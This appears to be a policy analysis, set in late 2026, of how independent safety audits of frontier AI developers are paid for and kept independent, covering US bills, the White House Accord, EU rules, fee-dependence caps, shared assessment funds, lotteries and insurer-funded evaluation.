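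The power to order another assessment resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements. Those checks were random and routine, but under the bill the under secretary would decide whether to order a new assessment. The under secretary could also require the developer to obtain it, and the developer might then be able to choose who checked its first assessor.

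Specialist evaluators could work as subcontractors to an IVO, under the same conflict-of-interest rules. The IVO, instead of the developer, might then hire a nonprofit that tests for biological risks. The nonprofit would depend less on the developer's goodwill, though the IVO would still need to keep the developer as a client.

### Prospects for the bill

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill and will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse when the White House announced its agreement with the six companies in September.

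If a later Congress passed the bill as written, it could replace Illinois's audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and gives SB 315 as an example of the laws it targets. The two sets of payment rules are so similar that little would change for auditors. But the summary also lists New York's RAISE Act, so New York could lose some of the duties that its levy on developers is meant to enforce.

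### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes the accord as saying that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

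The accord does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Because the accord has no rules on conflicts, it also has no cap on fee dependence and no ban on paying more for a good result.

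The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists them:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Assigned staff to watch over the safety of its models, signed up an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted basic standards for those controls and, if possible, had independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

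A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to apply. It might ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own work. American law forbids this conflict in audits of company accounts. Desai gives a similar example, in which a firm helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them.

The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company has committed only that it "will aim to" hold a board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

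Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Missing a deadline that the White House had published would still embarrass a company, so most or all companies will probably hire an auditor. It would be easier to hire a lenient one or to limit the audit to a few safe topics, and outsiders might never know. The auditor's report goes to the company's own directors, and neither Duball nor Rugaber and colleagues mention a step for publishing it.

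Desai has a commercial interest in this debate as chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. The article calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on audit quality. Established firms would meet such rules more easily than new competitors. The article does not propose limiting fees or changing who hires the auditor, either of which could reduce Schellman's business. Its criticism of the accord is still correct, because the accord does not define independence.

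### European audits of platforms and AI models

Europe has more experience with audits of this kind. The Digital Services Act, under which the EU charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, also makes each of them pay for a yearly independent audit. The platform chooses the auditor, but Article 37 of the act restricts the choice:

- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
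- The same organisation may not do these audits for a platform for more than ten years in a row.

The restriction on other services is clearer than the American ban on financial interests. An auditor could not advise a platform on how to assess its risks and then audit that assessment a few months later. The platform must also give the full audit report to the regulators and publish a version of it, from which it can remove confidential information.

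Platforms published their first audits in late 2024, and some auditors gave negative opinions. Hired auditors are evidently willing to criticise very large clients when the law gives them specific duties to check. This does not show that they were strict enough, because nobody repeated the audits with an assessor the platform had not chosen.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers less reason to help pay for more of them.

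Neither European text sets a numerical limit on fee dependence, so the EU's 15% threshold applies to the firm that audits a technology company's accounts, but not to firms that audit its handling of illegal content or evaluate its AI.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Contingent fees | Other ties to the client | Cap on fee dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Banned | No financial interest in either direction | None reported |
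| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | Bill | Banned | No financial interest in either direction | None |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Bill | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | None, but later rules could add one |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with hiring due by 31 December | No rule | No rule | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Banned | No related services for 12 months before or after | None |

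### What the rules do to an auditor's incentives

An auditor stands to gain from a lenient report when pV > dL, where V is the client's value to the auditor, p is how much more likely the auditor is to lose the client by reporting honestly, d is the chance that the leniency is exposed, and L is the auditor's loss if it is.

The bans on contingent fees and financial interests reduce V, because an auditor can no longer gain from a bonus or a rise in the value of its shares, but they leave the largest part of V, the fees from future audits. None of the American texts does much to reduce p. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum length for an IVO's contract and does not require a developer to explain why it dismissed an IVO. The Act's requirement that IVOs report imminent dangers may even increase p, since a developer is unlikely to renew the contract of an assessor that has just got its model suspended.

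The bill does more to increase d. The government would see the IVO's reports, could read the supporting material, and could order a second assessment. The law firms and news reports describe no auditor provisions in SB 315 or the accord that are as strong.

Its effect on L is mixed. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, broke the rules or had approved models whose precautions proved inadequate. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This incentive is well designed because an IVO worried about its licence would want its warnings on the record.

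But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. If an IVO knowingly concealed a weakness that later led to a $10 billion cyberattack in which nobody was hurt, the companies that lost money could not sue it. The section also sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break its rules, but none for IVOs.

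In an invented example, a developer pays an IVO $10 million a year. An honest adverse report would raise the IVO's chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, which would cost it $4 million on average. If it writes a soft report instead, there is a 5% chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence, which would cost it $40 million, and a 1% chance of a disaster for which a court would make it pay $300 million.

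| | Without immunity | With immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of losing the licence | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost of lawsuits | $3 million | None |
| Total expected cost of a soft report | $5 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost of an honest report | $4 million | $4 million |
| Cheaper choice | Honest report | Soft report |

With immunity, honesty would become the cheaper choice again only if the chance of losing the licence rose above 0.1. The government would need to check the IVO's work about twice as effectively to make up for the lack of lawsuits.

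There is a reasonable case for giving evaluators some protection from liability. The bill counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Few specialist evaluators could pay even a small part of the damages, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Without protection, careful evaluators might avoid the work, because a jury that knew about a disaster could easily decide that they should have predicted it. The threat of a $1 billion judgment also deters a firm with $20 million no more than the threat of a $20 million judgment, since either would take everything it has.

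These arguments support a limit on damages better than they support near-complete immunity. When Congress limited accountants' liability for securities fraud in 1995, it kept them liable for their own share of the loss. The bill would not extend its immunity to compliance auditors, who do easier work and could apparently still be sued.

### The case for a market of verifiers

Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). In this model, the government sets the level of safety developers must reach, and private organisations compete to find the best ways of checking it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for similar "regulatory markets".

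Supporters of private verifiers argue that AI changes faster than legislators can revise a law, and that agencies cannot pay what developers pay for technical staff. They say a private verifier could charge developers enough to hire good people and could change its tests as soon as they became outdated.

Competition might also produce better tests than a single government laboratory, which might use the same ones for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO applicant would propose its own benchmarks and explain how it would keep them up to date, and the under secretary would have to revoke its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. If one IVO found a better way to detect deceptive behaviour, others would have a reason to copy or improve on it.

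IVOs might compete on rigor if developers' customers, insurers and investors trusted rigorous reports more, but they might also compete to be the least likely to delay a release. The evidence from other industries is discouraging. Credit ratings became more generous and less informative as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P, and garages in New York passed more cars when they had competitors nearby. The rating agencies were not yet under a licensing system like the one proposed for IVOs, but New York did license the garages.

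Licences would exclude the worst verifiers only if the under secretary could recognise them. The bill requires a finding that "every element" of an applicant's plan is adequate, and making that finding takes much the same expertise that the government is assumed to lack. However, the bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on granting and revoking licences.

The small number of clients is a more basic problem. Perhaps eight companies would be large enough to need an IVO. If four IVOs shared them equally, charged the same fees and did no other work, each would get half its income from each of its two clients. To keep every client's share at or below 15%, an IVO with no other business would need at least seven of the eight companies as clients, which would leave almost no competition.

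An IVO could have both competitors and low fee dependence only if it earned most of its money elsewhere, as the big accounting and consulting firms already do. A cap on fee dependence would favour these firms over specialists in AI safety, even though the firms might know less about frontier models and have more consulting to sell. Accountants are already moving into this market. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company that combines an established audit of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents.

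Having few IVOs would also make the threat of revocation less believable. If there were only three and two were fully booked, the under secretary might hesitate to close the third, because that would leave some developers with no assessor. An IVO that knew this would fear revocation less and so, in the example above, would have less reason to be honest.

Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, barriers to entering the market and threats to their independence from the AI industry. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law. Developers would not need to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its licence, so that report would probably come too early to show whether any IVO had become lenient towards the developers paying it.

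## Proposals for caps, shared funds and assigned evaluators

None of the new American rules on AI audits caps the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer. Such a cap would be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose an assessor works for N developers that pay it equal amounts, and gets a share s of its income from elsewhere. Each developer then supplies (1 − s)/N of its income. To keep that share within a cap c, the assessor needs

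s ≥ 1 − cN

The table gives the minimum share of income that must come from elsewhere.

| Developers paying equal amounts | 10% cap | 15% cap | 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 25% |
| 6 | 40% | 10% | None |
| 8 | 20% | None | None |

Some developers will pay more than others, and the largest payer will reach the cap first. Under a 15% cap, an assessor funded by six developers would need 10% of its income from elsewhere if they all paid equal fees, but 62.5% if one of them supplied 40% of the fees.

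A cap also sets a minimum size for an evaluator. Under a 15% cap, an evaluator that charges a developer $1 million needs a total income of at least $6.7 million. A new evaluator with an income of $2 million could accept no more than $300,000 from any one developer, which might not pay for a thorough assessment.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid "material" dependence on any one client. They doubt that accountants' usual thresholds of 10% or 15% would suit a market as small as frontier AI, and suggest it may need a higher one. They add that an auditor could meet a cap more easily if it also had clients outside frontier AI or did other kinds of work. But selling that other work to the developers it audited would create the same conflict of interest that Enron's auditor had.

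A cap on each client's share of an evaluator's income does not limit the industry's total share. Under a 15% cap, seven developers could together supply all of an evaluator's income, at about 14.3% each. A separate cap on the industry's total share would solve this. If it were 50%, the evaluator would have to raise at least half its income elsewhere, regardless of how many developers it had as clients.

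### Free model use and donors with AI shares

The result also depends on what counts as income. Suppose an evaluator receives $10 million a year in donations and no cash from developers, but three developers each give it free model use worth $2 million at list prices. If the rule counts only cash, the industry's share is zero. If it counts the free use at list prices, each developer supplies 12.5% and the industry 37.5%. If it counts the free use at what it cost the developers to provide, and that was a quarter of the list price, each developer's share falls to 4.3%. The evaluator would therefore break a 10% cap on each developer's share if the free use were valued at list prices, but easily meet it if the use were valued at cost.

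List price is the better measure for public models because it is what the evaluator would otherwise have to pay. An unreleased model has no list price, so a rule would need a substitute, such as the price of the developer's most expensive public model. Valuing free use is practical. MATS, a charity that trains AI safety researchers, estimates in its *Financial Transparency* that the access it received from OpenAI in 2026 was worth $120,000. Donors can also replace free access with cash, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing.

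Money from outside the industry may not be independent of it either. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much AI safety work.

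Bak-Coleman documents connections but no case in which a donor changed an evaluator's findings. A donor who owns shares in a developer also has less power over an evaluator than the developer does, since the donor cannot withhold a model. But these connections still matter for a cap. Suppose an evaluator has a 15% cap, gets 15% of its income from each of three clients, and raises the other 55% from donors. If one donor with a large stake in one of those clients provides 40% of the evaluator's income, that donor and the client together provide 55%. A cap should at least require evaluators to disclose their main donors' holdings in the companies they assess.

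### Rules on shares and other business

Assessors' employees may also own shares in the developers they audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own them if they disclosed them. The exception exists because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and been paid partly in shares, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Someone who had recently left a developer could also work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit.

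Brundage and colleagues recognise that a subcontractor could do most of the work on an audit while somebody else appeared to lead it. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. They also suggest a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a developer. It says no frontier company should own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also calls for each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. A lenient evaluator would then risk being contradicted by another evaluator at the same company. The letter's independence conditions do not limit the fee for the evaluation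 itself.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. But the White House accord leaves developers to hire their own auditors.

### An AI Assessment Fund

In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending related to general-purpose AI (data centres, chips and other lasting assets). Koivula and Tlaie put this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies. The whole fund would be several times larger.

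Spending has since grown. The table uses companies' plans for 2026 from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
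| Total | Up to $740 billion | $370 million |

The true figure would be lower, because total capital spending includes warehouses, offices and data centres for ordinary cloud services. If half of that spending went on general-purpose AI, these four companies would contribute $185 million a year, more than twice the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. At $400,000 per person, that would pay for about 460 people. The field recently employed only a few hundred, so the fund might run out of qualified people to hire before it had spent all its money.

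Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and the data centres they use appear in the accounts of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. It would be fairer to charge developers for all the computing power they use to build models, whether they own or rent it.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. Developers could then help decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable before the fund commissioned any assessments.

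The proposal relies on companies agreeing to pay. It calls for sanctions on those that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund can do little to a company that is free to leave. On the figures above, Amazon would provide 30% of the money, so if it left, the fund would have to cut its work by about that much or ask philanthropists to fill the gap.

### How the AI Safety Fund changed hands

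The plan builds on the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started with several philanthropic donors in October 2023. That fund is much smaller, at just over $10 million in all, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In its second round of grants, it gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo Research and SecureBio, which also do work for developers.

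Companies are evidently willing to pay into a shared fund for safety research. But the fund makes research grants and does not commission assessments of the companies that pay into it, so nobody knows whether they would have kept paying after a harsh assessment.

The fund's independence also proved fragile. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, initially ran it with an advisory committee of independent experts, grantmaking specialists and experts from AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over the fund and now manages the remaining money. There is no sign that the Forum has misused it, but the founders of a larger fund should name a replacement administrator from the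 start.

### A compulsory fund that assigns the work

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a fund that developers would have to pay into by law. It would work roughly like this:

1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kinds of work.
2. A separately governed fund administrator collects fees from companies in advance, on a sliding scale.
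3. IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan with their methods and the evidence they need.
4. The administrator rejects plans that fall short on expertise or security, and only then compares prices. A committee whose members serve fixed terms oversees the choice.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection and submitting the final report.

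The administrator would not need to see the findings, and an IVO would not earn more for discovering more failures. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto this work. The oversight body would also review some assessments at random to look for lenient findings, which developers have no reason to dispute.

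If a developer refused to pay, the administrator could take legal action and use reserves in the meantime. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a weaker, voluntary arrangement, in which Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, so the board can rule against it without immediately losing income. But the trust will eventually need more money from Meta, which gives the board some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

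Companies would have no role in governing the compulsory fund, so politicians would probably have the best chance of capturing it. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, much as the SEC does for the US audit regulator, whose budget it recently cut. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to put the oversight body outside government, partly to avoid official salary limits. That could protect it from some political pressure, but would give a private organisation a lot of power. The fund administrator would operate under the oversight body, so anyone who controlled that body might influence both the licences and the money.

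No American state has created a fund like this. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognise IVOs but does not require developers to use one.

### Lotteries and government assignment

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that stayed out could keep hiring their own auditors. The plan would therefore need to pressure developers to join, for example through a rule that government departments may buy AI only from members.

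Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so they propose having private auditors do the testing under government oversight. But a president who could control the clearinghouse might also influence which auditors it assigned to a favoured company.

A lottery would remove most of that discretion. It would also protect the auditor, because a harsh report would not affect its chance of getting the next job. Under a cap, the client would still choose who gets that job. Gujarat assigns pollution auditors by lottery, but from a much larger pool.

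Suppose eight evaluators have licences, only three can test for biological risks, and one of those three employs people who own shares in the developer. The administrator would then draw between the other two, which is still useful because the developer does not make the choice. The administrator could hold a separate draw for each specialty and assign evaluators for two or three years at a time. It could also give better odds to evaluators whose past work has held up under review, since a pure lottery rewards good and bad work equally.

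The government could also do some tests itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, and the auditor needed sensitive information. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could examine security and governance, with firms chosen for each audit from a common pool based on their expertise.

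The study describes who does audits in each industry but does not measure which systems work best. Its plan would also need a much larger public body, potentially with hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. Even $15 million, the highest estimate of the American testing centre's budget, would pay for only 75 people at $200,000 each. Stein and colleagues propose funding the system with a mix of public money and industry fees. If developers refused to pay voluntary fees, the government would have to make the fees compulsory or cover the whole cost.

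### Matching developers' money with public money

A legislature could require public money to make up a fixed share of an evaluation fund. If the government contributes G and must supply a share g of the total, then

largest possible fund = G ÷ g

If Congress put in $20 million a year, an equal match like the one at the Health Effects Institute would limit the fund to $40 million. If public money had to make up only a quarter of the fund, the limit would be $80 million, and at a tenth it would be $200 million. If a tenth came from public money and six developers paid the rest equally, each developer would supply 15% of the fund.

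A small public share therefore allows a large fund that meets a per-developer cap, but the industry pays for nearly all of it. Matching industry money equally with public money limits the industry's influence but requires far more than Congress has been willing to spend on testing AI.

Under a strict matching rule, the government would withhold money whenever developers did. It would be safer for the government to contribute regardless, with a limit only on how much the fund may accept from industry. If developers withdrew, the public money would still support some assessments. However, the government could cut its contribution after an unwelcome report on a company it favoured, unless the law fixed the sum for several years.

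### Assessments paid for by insurers

Insurance and safety inspection have gone together before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organisations that now check cars and many other products.

An AI insurer could hire an evaluator before setting a developer's premium and charge less if the developer's precautions were good. Brundage and colleagues think having insurers pay evaluators deserves particular attention. A developer might look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

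Insurers learned about boiler risks from frequent explosions, but frontier AI has no such record of catastrophes. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers also lack trusted outside assessments to base prices on. They propose licensing IVOs first and letting an insurance market grow from the IVOs' work. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, but the argument is reasonable. It also means that insurers probably cannot pay for the first assessments.

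Even a well-informed insurer would care too little about the largest disasters, because a policy has a maximum payout. In an invented example, a policy pays up to $500 million:

| Event | Yearly chance | Total damage | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious data breach | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Catastrophic cyberattack | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $0.5 million |

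The catastrophe costs society twice as much as the breach on average, but the insurer has ten times as much reason to pay for tests related to the breach. An insurer may also owe nothing if victims cannot prove in court that the developer was responsible. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would work only with strong liability laws.

Large developers could do without insurance and bear their own losses. A government could prevent this by requiring insurance by law or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, by buying frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. For now, insurance seems better suited to ordinary business uses of AI. For example, Desai reports that the new service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company retests AI agents every quarter.

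### Keeping skilled staff and secure access

A shared fund can buy computing power as well as staff time. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in African languages or settings. In three of them, African teams designed the tests but relied on outsiders for computing power or access to models, often through several short-term gifts of credits. Adan and colleagues judged these teams only partly independent, because the teams could not be sure of repeating their tests on later models. The two teams they rated as highly independent controlled their own resources. One used its own institution's hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding.

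The study can't measure how much control of resources matters, because it covers so few cases and includes that control in its definition of independence. It does support giving evaluators a computing budget for several years. A fund could do this more easily than a developer, which might want to withdraw its credits. Access to unreleased models would still require the developer's consent, a law mandating access, or an insurer willing to deny cover to developers that refuse.

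Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, particularly if the same evaluator works for their rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on monitored devices or at the developer's offices. They also suggest running the tests in secure environments that the developer cannot watch, so that it cannot learn the questions and train its next model to answer them. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried software that protects both sides in such tests with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

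A developer could also use security as an excuse to keep out a strict evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body, instead of the developer, check evaluators' staff and computer security. An arbitrator could then order a company to provide the information an assessment needed. If the company still withheld it, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company would not pass by withholding information.

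No design can quickly create more experts, though Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for training and new entrants. They also warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and beliefs about which AI risks matter, so they would include people who know the schools, hospitals or offices where customers use the system. If the administrator chose evaluators mainly by price, those evaluators could lose their best staff to the developers they were assessing.
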